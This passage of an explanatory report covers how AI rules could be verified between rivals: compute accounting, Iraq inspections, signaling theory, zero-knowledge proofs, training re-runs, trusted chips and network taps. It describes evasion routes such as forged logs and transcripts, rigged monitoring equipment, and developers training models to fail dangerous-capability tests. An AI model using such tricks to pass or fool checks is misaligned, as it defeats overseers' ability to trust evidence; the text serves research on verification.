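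To notice missing jobs, the verifier needs a total that does not come from the log. Harack and colleagues suggest using an input with a known, finite quantity, such as computing power. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms that the logged jobs used 6.9 million of them, hidden jobs can have used at most 300,000, and probably fewer because some chips will have been idle. A forbidden job that needs several million chip-hours cannot have run there that month.

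A computation may have run in a data centre that the verifier does not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates accounting for known data centres from establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. A count of known chips does not directly set an upper limit on how many a state has made in secret. Harack and colleagues think it still allows a rough estimate, because the money and skilled people a country uses for known chip production are not available for secret production.

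Iraq shows how badly a verifier can go wrong by relying on declarations. Before 1990, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared. The Washington Institute says these inspections "utterly failed" to uncover a nuclear weapons programme that cost billions of dollars. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes in full, and inspectors had to verify the declarations, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq still concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), outsiders learned of it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute.

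### Why absence is harder to show than presence

After 1991, Iraq had to prove that it no longer had prohibited weapons. Harack and colleagues describe why such negative claims are harder to prove than positive ones. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as the established way to prove that one has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. To show that it lacks the capability, it has to supply a lot of varied evidence, and a doubter can always suggest another place to look. A government can give a convincing account of what one research team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can publish its laws and point to prosecutions under them, but it cannot easily show that it isn't secretly breaking those laws itself.

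A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, since the testers may have prompted it poorly. A developer that wants a low score can do this on purpose, and an outsider who sees only the score may not notice.

Negative claims are easier to check when there are few places to look, because a verifier can check every chip in one building but can't search every building in a country. Harack and colleagues therefore expect verification to start from declared sites, objects and people, about which the prover has made definite claims. Verifiers then look separately for omissions, both to find them and to deter provers from leaving things out.

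### Authenticity

Evidence is authentic if it comes from the source that the prover names and nobody has altered it. LMArena collected the Llama 4 votes itself, so it had little reason to doubt that they were authentic, but most outside verifiers must rely on material from the prover. Suppose a developer sends a verifier 3,000 transcripts in which its model refuses dangerous requests. The model may have produced them all, but the developer could also have used a more cautious model or had its staff write the refusals. Nothing in the text of a transcript establishes where it came from.

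A developer that doubts its own transcripts can question the model again, but an outsider who asks the developer to do this will only receive more text, which could also be fabricated. Job logs have the same weakness. The data centre's operator could record a forbidden job as a permitted one of the same size, and the chip-hours would still add up. Anyone with access to a log can type a false entry in seconds, which is much easier than building a dummy missile.

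The forger's main difficulty is keeping the evidence consistent. A job that occupied a thousand chips for a week should also show up in the electricity use, the traffic between the chips and what the staff remember. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews among their possible methods, partly because the answers may contradict one another or the records. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well interviews would work, since that depends on how well accomplices can lie.

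Physical evidence can also be false. Harack and colleagues mention that a state could deliver the promised number of chips after secretly modifying them to serve its own purposes. A recipient who only counted the chips would conclude that the state had kept its word.

### Incentive

How much a verifier should worry about this depends on what the prover would gain by deceiving it. Harack and colleagues design their checks for states that try to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around the checks. They borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography, where Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced it in 2007 for a party that cheats only if it is unlikely to be caught.

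Let *G* be what the prover gains from undetected cheating, *L* what it loses if the verifier catches it, and *d* the probability that the verifier does. Cheating pays on average if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which is the same as

*d* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If the prover's loss from being caught is four times its gain from cheating undetected, a 20% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. In the data centre with a complete log, the verifier would need to sample only 23 jobs. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, the chance has to be about 91%, which takes 239 jobs. A verifier can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it, and can inspect fewer jobs when penalties are heavier. But if the prover can remove the forbidden jobs from the log and nobody has another way to find them, the chance of detection, *d*, is zero and no penalty is large enough.

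Volkswagen's conduct fits this formula only in part. The company sold the affected cars in the United States for about seven years, and the affair eventually cost it more than €30 billion. The people responsible may have thought detection extremely unlikely. They may also not have expected to pay the cost themselves, a possibility left out of the formula because it represents the prover as a single person. A minister who authorises a secret project may also leave office before anyone discovers it.

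The formula also does not help when the prover no longer minds being discovered. A state that expects a decisive advantage within weeks may go ahead even if it is certain to be caught, as long as the others cannot respond in time.

### When a statement is informative

Verifiers also have to decide how much to trust what a prover says about itself. A statement is informative only if provers are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that anyone can freely make and nobody can check. If every company says it complies, whether or not it does, the claim should leave a verifier exactly as uncertain as before. Cheap talk can still be useful between parties whose interests mostly agree. For example, two rival laboratories that fear the same kind of accident may have good reason to believe each other's warnings about it.

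A costly signal can be informative even when interests conflict. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains this with education. Suppose employers cannot observe ability, and able workers produce 2 units of value while others produce 1. Getting an amount of education *y* takes effort equivalent to *y* in pay for a less able worker, but only *y*/2 for an able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, *y**, and 1 to everybody else. Less able workers skip the education if 2 − *y** is less than 1, so *y** must be above 1. Able workers get it if 2 − *y**/2 is more than 1, so *y** must be below 2. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by requiring 1.5, even if the education teaches nothing.

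The signal has to cost dishonest developers more than honest ones. A long safety report may be expensive, but a dishonest developer can write one for the same price. A developer could instead put down a deposit that it loses if inspectors find a violation. This costs a developer more if it breaks the rules, provided the inspectors are likely to notice. If they are unlikely to notice, a cheating developer can afford the deposit too, so the signal is useful only when some verification is already possible.

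#### Why silence can be evidence

When a prover can disclose a fact that others are able to check, its silence may be informative. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why. Suppose five developers have models that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, where 5 is best, and each can either publish its true score or keep quiet. If all five keep quiet, customers assume that each model has the average score of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 do better by publishing. The average among the rest is then 2, which gives the developer with 3 a reason to publish. The developer with 2 follows, because customers would otherwise assume a score of 1.5. Only the developer with 1 is left, and customers can work out its score from its silence.

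This argument relies on several conditions that often fail for AI companies, so regulators cannot always assume the worst of a company that withholds a result. One condition is that customers know the company has a result to publish, but a developer that never ran the test is also silent. Arena users who had never heard of Meta's other variants could not hold the company's silence about them against it.

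The developer must also be unable to publish anything misleading. This requires that someone has already solved the problems of identity and authenticity, and has stopped the developer from running many tests and publishing only the best results. Some claims are hard to prove through disclosure. For example, no single document would prove that a state has no secret AI project.

A further condition is that disclosure does no harm beyond the effect of the news itself. If showing a result exposes a model's weights or training method, a developer with an excellent result may keep quiet, and it may have more worth stealing than its competitors have. Everybody also has to agree on which results are good. A state may want its allies to think its military AI is powerful and arms inspectors to think it is weak, so it may prefer to keep both uncertain.

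An agreement can restore some of the pressure to disclose by treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. This gives a state that has complied a strong reason to let inspectors in, unless it has something else to protect.

### Secrecy

An inspection may reveal more than whether the prover is following the rule. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In an AI data centre, inspectors might learn how a company trains its models or what its customers do with them. Harack and colleagues point out that the location of chips can also be sensitive, since a military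 that depends on them will not want a potential attacker to know where they all are. The prover may also suspect that the verifier's test software has a second, secret purpose.

Coe and Vaynman call the resulting conflict the transparency-security trade-off, and use a mathematical model to show how it can prevent agreements. In the model, one state may try to arm secretly while another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, in which case everybody finds out at once. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. The total chance that cheating comes to light is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). Let *S* be the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* the other state's gain from the new weapons, and *k* the cost of trying to get them. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the second state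 has no reason to cheat secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With the invented values λ = 0.2, *G* = 40, *S* = 10 and *k* = 1, the right-hand side is 7, so τ must be at least 62.5%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, which they call the security requirement. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example is 70%, the states can agree on any level of monitoring between 62.5% and 70%. If it is 50%, no level is acceptable to both, even though an agreement would save both the cost of an arms race.

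Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could make the monitoring good enough and neither would have a reason to refuse it. The theorem suggests that arms control is so rare less because states can cheat secretly than because the inspections that would expose cheating also expose other things.

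#### Iraq and the inspectors

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Saddam Hussein still obstructed the UN's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so mainly to protect himself, because the United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

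Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), the inspections eventually left Iraq largely disarmed, but nobody outside the country believed it, and American analysts came to assume that the regime was deceiving them because it still had weapons. This resembles Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, except that here disclosure could have led to the prover's death. The officials had some grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had hidden whole programmes before and had often delayed inspectors for an hour or two while its staff cleared a site. But a guilty regime and a frightened one would both have kept inspectors out of the palaces, so the refusals were weak evidence for either explanation. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none of the suspected weapons.

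Historians and officials have disagreed about Saddam's motives. Postwar investigators concluded that he wanted Iran or his enemies at home to believe that he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing captured recordings in which he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. They also note that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. That is good evidence that his safety mattered, although he may have had more than one motive.

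Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that without the trade-off, there would have been no war. This is harder to accept because it assumes that a clean result would have satisfied the American government. Their model also assumes that monitoring may miss an attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. Inspectors of AI systems would have to deal with false alarms too, for example when a permitted job uses chips in the same way as a forbidden one.

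Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be most severe when the restricted activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when it shares a site with other secrets. Training one of the largest AI models is neither small nor quick, which should make it easier to monitor. But the same chips can serve a hospital or an army, and a data centre may hold the secrets of many customers.

An independent inspector could see everything and report only whether the prover has complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but only if both sides trust the inspector. Saddam Hussein had good reason to believe that some of the UN inspectors in Iraq also worked for the CIA.

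## Proving claims about a system without handing it over

A developer can use cryptography and special hardware to convince a verifier of a fact about a model without showing the model to anyone. This can replace part of an independent inspector's work. Researchers are working on four main techniques, each of which solves some but not all of the problems of identity, completeness, authenticity and secrecy.

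### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to let a developer show that a model with secret weights achieved a stated test score.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out steps for proving a language model's test score. The developer and an auditor first agree on the model's architecture (the plan of its calculations, without the weights), a scoring method and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short string computed from them. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the weights from the string, or to find different weights that give the same string. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the commitment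 is published, because a developer who saw them earlier could train a model specially for them. The developer then runs the test and sends a proof that the committed weights produced the score.

The auditor can check the proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of very large sums, and a method called sumcheck makes it possible to check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims that they add up to 10. The formula

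f(x, z) = 3 + x − 2z

gives the four numbers when x and z are each 0 or 1, and it also has a value for any other x and z. The check then has three steps:

1. The developer sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 5, and works out g(5) = 14. The developer supports this value by sending h(z) = f(5, z) = 8 − 2z, and the auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
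3. The auditor picks another random number, say 7, and works out h(7) = −6. The developer uses its commitment to prove the value of f at this one point. Since f(5, 7) = 3 + 5 − 14 = −6, the auditor accepts.

A developer that claimed a sum of 11 would have to send a false line in step 1, such as 4 + 3x, which meets the true line only at x = 0. Unless the auditor happens to pick 0, the developer has to defend another false value in step 2, and it will almost certainly contradict its own commitment eventually. Real systems often pick from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so there is practically no chance that the auditor picks one where the false and true values match. Each step halves the problem, so a billion numbers need only about 30 steps. The messages in this example reveal something about the four numbers, but real protocols mask the messages with random values.

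#### What the proofs cost

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured several proof systems on the same kinds of hardware. For a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens, proving the calculations of one layer took 47.8 seconds, 249 times as long as running the layer normally. Proving all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes.

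Liang and colleagues report proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. The auditor needs less than half a second to check the result. These figures were calculated by timing each component separately on made-up numbers and adding the times together, so a complete proof may take longer. The developer also has to compute the commitment once per model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion weights. If that rate held for a trillion weights, the commitment would take about a day and a half on a single chip.

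These times are for scoring a text that the auditor supplies. Proving that a model wrote a particular answer is harder, because the model runs again for every token. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, one token at a time. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues write that the developers of one such system, DeepProve, report up to 86 tokens a minute for a model with 270 million weights. At that speed, proving 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take 12 days on one machine. On its own blog, without peer review, a company called Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, which would reduce the time to about eight hours.

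*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of work. Giving up some secrecy can also save time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of a run, then reveals only one path through the network for checking. An earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. However, the faster method's proofs contain some of the model's weights, so a verifier that requested enough proofs could start to reconstruct the model.

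#### What they leave unproved

The proven score may belong to a slightly different model than the one in use. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded decimals, so Liang and colleagues prove the score of a converted copy. More importantly, a proof about the committed weights does not show that customers are using them. To show that, the developer would also have to prove that at least a random sample of its ordinary answers came from those weights.

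A valid proof can also mislead a customer who wants to know how large a model is. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider chooses weights that make most of the calculation pointless. The model has the advertised number of weights and the proof is correct, but a much smaller model could have produced the same answers.

Proof software can contain mistakes. Xia and colleagues found that, in one version of a published system, they could alter the weights and the verifier would still accept the proof, because the code failed to connect the weights to the claim. Anyone relying on the software therefore has to check it first, which is verification in the engineer's sense.

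### Re-running parts of a training run

Some rules apply to how a developer trains a model, such as which data it may use or how much compute. Proving every step of a large training run in zero knowledge currently takes far too much computation. Even for a limited kind of fine-tuning, Xia and colleagues found that proving a training step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. The developer can instead record the run and have the verifier repeat randomly chosen parts of it, which takes less computation.

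Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning" in 2021, and Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that it could help enforce rules on large training runs. Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud added statistical checks the same year. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a verifier can use these checks to test whether the declared data were used at the declared time. Liu and Sharma point out in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that such a check does not rule out extra, undeclared data.

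*SciCheck* (2026) gives a clear version of the basic procedure. The trainer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, it records the weights and other settings at the start, the data used, and the weights at the end. It then hashes the records, computing a short string from each that would change if the record did. It combines these strings in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one string is left. The trainer publishes this string, which commits the trainer to all the records. With 1,024 records, the trainer can later show that one of them belongs to the set by revealing ten other strings.

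A random number generated after the trainer made the commitment determines which segments the verifier checks. For each segment, the verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the steps on the recorded data, and compares the result with the recorded end weights.

#### Why repeating a calculation is difficult

The two results rarely agree exactly, because computers round numbers and AI chips do not always add them in the same order. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. These differences grow over many steps.

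*SciCheck* compares the size of the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment. But any tolerance for honest differences also gives a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. The alternative is to force the chips to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. There is still no efficient solution for one common way of dividing a large model among chips.

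#### A single false segment

Random sampling works well when violations are common, but a trainer may need only one to cheat. It could record an innocent run and, in the last segment, replace the weights with those of a secretly trained model. If the run has 10,000 segments and the verifier reruns 300 at random, it has only a 3% chance of picking the false one. The verifier should also check any segment in which the weights changed by an unusually large amount.

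Liu and Sharma make smaller changes harder to hide. At every step, their program multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random numbers and records the results, which are much shorter than the weights. With *k* such results for a row of weights, changing *k* or fewer weights in that row always changes at least one result, so a trainer cannot secretly adjust just a few weights between two recorded steps. In tests with models of up to 2 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is a researcher submitting a paper, but probably not when it is a government.

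The records also require a lot of storage. One copy of Llama 3.1's 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces this by dividing a fine-tuning run into blocks of layers and steps and storing only the values at the edges of each block. The verifier can recompute the values inside. Xia and colleagues report that this method made training 11% to 36% slower and still produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples on a model with 14 billion weights.

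A developer whose training record passes a check may still have continued training afterwards or carried out a second run elsewhere. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the starting model, the data, the training rules and the number of steps before training begins, so that the trainer cannot change the plan later. But even an agreed plan may contain data or code written to pass a check that re-runs only part of the training, and Baker and colleagues list testing for such tricks as an unsolved problem.

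To repeat a segment, the verifier needs the weights, training data and code, which the developer wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs could protect the weights and data if they became computationally practical. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs generally don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too. The other option is to repeat the segment on a computer that doesn't reveal what it processes.

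### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. Some NVIDIA AI chips already have one. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, and the manufacturer vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip of that type.

Suppose a government has secret test questions about biological weapons and a company has secret model weights. Both sides first examine and approve a program that runs the test and outputs only a score. The chip loads the program, computes its hash and signs the hash. Each side checks that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the approved program before sending its encrypted secrets. The program decrypts them inside a protected area of the chip, runs the test and releases the score, so neither side sees the other's secrets.

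OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used a small public model and public biology questions instead of secret ones. Nobody had much reason to attack it, so it tested the procedure more than the security.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how a verifier can confirm that the model serving customers is the one that was tested. Protected chips sign a hash of the weights during the test and again during deployment, and the verifier checks that the hashes match. The model runs on ordinary AI hardware at close to its normal speed, so this method needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof.

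In return, both sides have to trust the chip. Anyone who extracts its key can sign false statements. Physical attacks have weakened trust in current chips, and they are a particular concern here because the prover usually has the chip in its own building. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. A government may also suspect that the manufacturer has built in a secret way to read the data, particularly if the manufacturer is in a rival country.

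Even a perfect chip can only sign statements about its own work, so a statement that it ran the approved model gives no information about the thousands of other chips in the building.

### Recording network traffic

Large AI jobs use many chips, which must exchange data. A network tap is a device that copies this traffic as it passes. Taps can cover a whole data centre and, unlike the prover's own records, provide evidence from the machines themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that without taps, a trainer could commit to a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

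Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how states could use taps without exposing each other's secrets. The tap hashes the traffic and gives the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to load the matching data into a closed computer system, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation. The system then releases a short answer in an agreed form, such as confirmation that the job used an approved model. The original data never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

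Harack and colleagues also propose special-purpose hardware in data centres, together with a "mutually verified data centre", which both sides have inspected thoroughly enough to trust with their secrets. The researchers think that, with a serious effort, states could use this approach to verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. The shared facility can be fairly small because it repeats only a sample of the jobs. If a verifier checks 300 of 100,000 equally large jobs, the repeats need 0.3% of the original compute. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

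The main technical gap is in the analysis. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to establish from recorded traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work. They expect that states could get around both taps and on-chip security until much more research is done. Taps between servers also miss the traffic among chips inside the same server, and they provide no information about data centres where none are installed.

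#### Simpler rules and closer controls

If a rule only bans a site from training very large models, limiting the connections between chips can be enough, and a verifier may not need to know exactly what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text is much smaller than the updates that chips exchange in training. A connection that carries 400 kilobytes a second can deliver 100 tokens a second to each of a thousand users, at four bytes per token, but it would need more than three weeks to send one full set of 405 billion weights. However, developers might compress the updates or exchange them less often, and Harack and colleagues assume that training across many small sites will become practical.

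*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a property that ordinary use of models has and large-scale training lacks, and presents protocols to check for this property without revealing confidential information.

Controls can also sit next to the chip. In 2024, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor accompanies each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart explain that the processor could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and that the enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and fit existing chips. Whoever controls the rules of a processor that can block connections can also stop the prover's work, which goes beyond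 verification.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would combine taps with zero-knowledge proofs to avoid the need for a shared data centre. The trainer commits to its plan and to intermediate results, while the taps record the traffic between servers. When the verifier picks a step, the trainer repeats it and proves in zero knowledge that the results match both the commitments and the traffic. For a $100 million training run, they estimate that this would cost the trainer an extra $2 million to $10 million, mostly for making the calculations repeatable. The system doesn't exist yet. They expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or models that use only part of their weights for each token, though both are important in leading AI systems.

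### Equipment that neither side trusts

When a tap or a shared data centre is used, the prover fears that its secrets will leak through the equipment, and the verifier fears that the prover has rigged the equipment to report compliance. Each side therefore has to verify the equipment before relying on it.

Inspection alone cannot rule out a secret function in a modern chip, because the chip contains billions of parts and altering a few could be enough to add one. Cankaya therefore advises each state to distrust every chip it did not make itself, even after an inspection. In his design, processors from different suppliers compute the same hashes separately, and any difference between their results shows that something is wrong. The prover also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out. Because a hash depends only on its input data, the prover can recompute it and would notice if somebody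 had replaced it with a hidden message.

The tap might still leak data by radio or sound, so the design includes sensors for such signals. It also includes guards from different backgrounds who watch one another. If the prover switched off a tap, the verifier would notice because the hashes would stop arriving. To cheat, the prover would have to make the equipment send false hashes that still look right when the verifier asks for the data behind them. An attacker could practise this in secret on a copy of the system, and try it on the real one only when it worked reliably.

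Faults are another difficulty, since a cosmic ray can change a single bit in a computer's memory and stop the hashes from matching. A prover that can blame every mismatch on a fault has less reason to fear detection, but an agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya suggests testing the system in advance to learn its usual errors, and having both sides agree on a procedure in which the prover reveals more and more until they can tell an error from a violation.

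### The nuclear precedent

Arms control experts have worked on the same problem for decades. When a state says an object due for dismantling is a nuclear warhead, an inspector may want to confirm it isn't a dummy. Radiation measurements could show this, but they could also reveal how the warhead works.

One solution is an information barrier, a closed device that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. The host state has to be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't built it to show green every time. Britain and Norway worked together on such a device. A standard way to gain confidence is to make several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The host keeps any copy that has measured a real warhead.

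Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston went further in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), designing a measurement that never records the secret. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the object onto detectors. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the detectors would normally form an image of the inside. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with the opposite of the expected count.

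Suppose both sides agree that every detector should read 1,000 after the measurement. The host knows that 300 neutrons will reach one detector and 700 will reach another, so it secretly starts them at 700 and 300. Both then end at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If the host has replaced the warhead with a dummy and 500 neutrons reach the first detector, it will read 1,200.

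The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit the dummy. To guard against this, the protocol also uses a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is real, for example because it came from a missile chosen at random. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. If one set suits the dummy and the other suits the real warhead, the host has a 50% chance of not being caught. After ten repetitions, the chance is 1 in 1,024.

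Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations, and a laboratory experiment published in 2016 used it to compare patterns of metal cubes. The detectors need no electronics, which removes many of the places where either side could hide something. AI verifiers lack this advantage, because they need computers to check computers. They can still use randomness in the same way, by requiring the prover to prepare its evidence before it knows what the verifier will choose.

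The protocol shows that two objects are alike, but not that the reference object is a warhead. The inspector has to establish that in some other way.

### A proven score and a safe model

The AI techniques have a similar limit, since they establish which computation took place but not whether it was the right one to run. To support the earlier claim that a model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed weights scored below the agreed limit on questions the auditor chose. But a low score is as hard to interpret here as when a developer tests its own model. The developer could even train the model to fail such questions, and the proof of its low score would still be valid.

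Claims about the trial with biology graduates are even harder to prove, because much of the trial does not happen on a computer. Cryptography can show what the model told the graduates, but not what they understood or whether they followed the rules of the trial.

Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a general guarantee of safety, and Baker and colleagues say that a separate analysis has to determine whether a rule addresses the danger it is meant to prevent. That analysis belongs to internal verification and validation, where someone with full access to a model can try different tests and find out what they miss. If the analysis produces a better test, verifiers can often use it with the same equipment. In Liang and colleagues' system, for example, a new scoring method changes only the last part of the proof.

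The four techniques compare as follows:

| Technique | What it establishes | What it assumes | What it costs | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test | The committed weights produced this score | The cryptography is sound and the proof software is correct | Hundreds of times the normal running time in recent measurements | That customers use the same model |
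| Re-running parts of a training run | The sampled segments match the record | The trainer cannot predict the sample, and honest re-runs give nearly the same result | Up to about a third more training time in recent tests, plus storage and re-runs | That no other training took place |
| Trusted execution environment | A particular chip ran the approved program | Nobody has extracted the chip's key, and the manufacturer is honest | Little extra running time | What all the other chips did |
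| Network taps with a mutually verified data centre | The sampled traffic matches the declared work | Both sides can verify and guard the equipment | A target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | What happened inside servers or at undeclared sites |

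## How far the distinction holds

Trager treats external verification as internal verification with further technical difficulties added. If he is right, an inspector faces every problem a developer faces with its own model, plus problems of identity, completeness, authenticity, incentive and secrecy. Rivals could then never verify a rule that developers cannot check on their own systems, however good the equipment. A simple argument for this view mostly holds, but only when both parties check the same property and one of them can do everything the other can.

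### Why the outsider's task is at least as hard

Computer scientists often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by explaining how a solution to the harder one would also solve the easier one. Here the argument has three steps:

1. The party that controls a system can do anything to it that an outsider can do, such as asking it questions, reading its weights or repeating a step of its training.
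2. If an outsider has a method that establishes some property of the system, the controlling party can therefore use the same method.
3. So if nobody can establish a property with full control, nobody can establish it with less.

For example, no developer can currently show that its model will never give useful help with a biological weapon, so a foreign government can't establish this either, whatever cryptographic proofs or network taps the developer offers.

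*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the checks that different kinds of access allow. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs, which is enough for test questions and hand-written attacks. With white-box access, the auditor can run the same checks and can also use the weights to calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail, study its internal workings, and fine-tune it to look for hidden capabilities. This fits step 1, since more access never takes a check away.

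Access also varies in kind. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. Even with all the weights, an auditor needs these records to evaluate the training data, but the records alone are not enough to run the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because an answer from the system is definitely evidence about the system, while other material may be less conclusive. This is a good reason to query the system directly, provided the auditor knows which system is answering.

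The argument is about access, not skill. A government with classified knowledge of weapons may ask better questions than the developer and discover a danger the developer missed. But the developer could have discovered it too, if it had known what to ask.

### When the prover helps

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so an outsider who receives a proof from a developer may have less work to do than the developer had. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can be true of checking how good a trained model is.

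The lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) illustrates the problem with a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000. The buyer tries it and finds that it is right 80% of the time. Measuring this takes a modest number of random examples, however complicated the model is. Knowing whether 80% is good is much harder. Another model of the same type might reach 95%, or the data might be so unpredictable that none could do better than 81%. To find out alone, the buyer would have to train the best possible model, which is the work it wanted to pay the seller to do.

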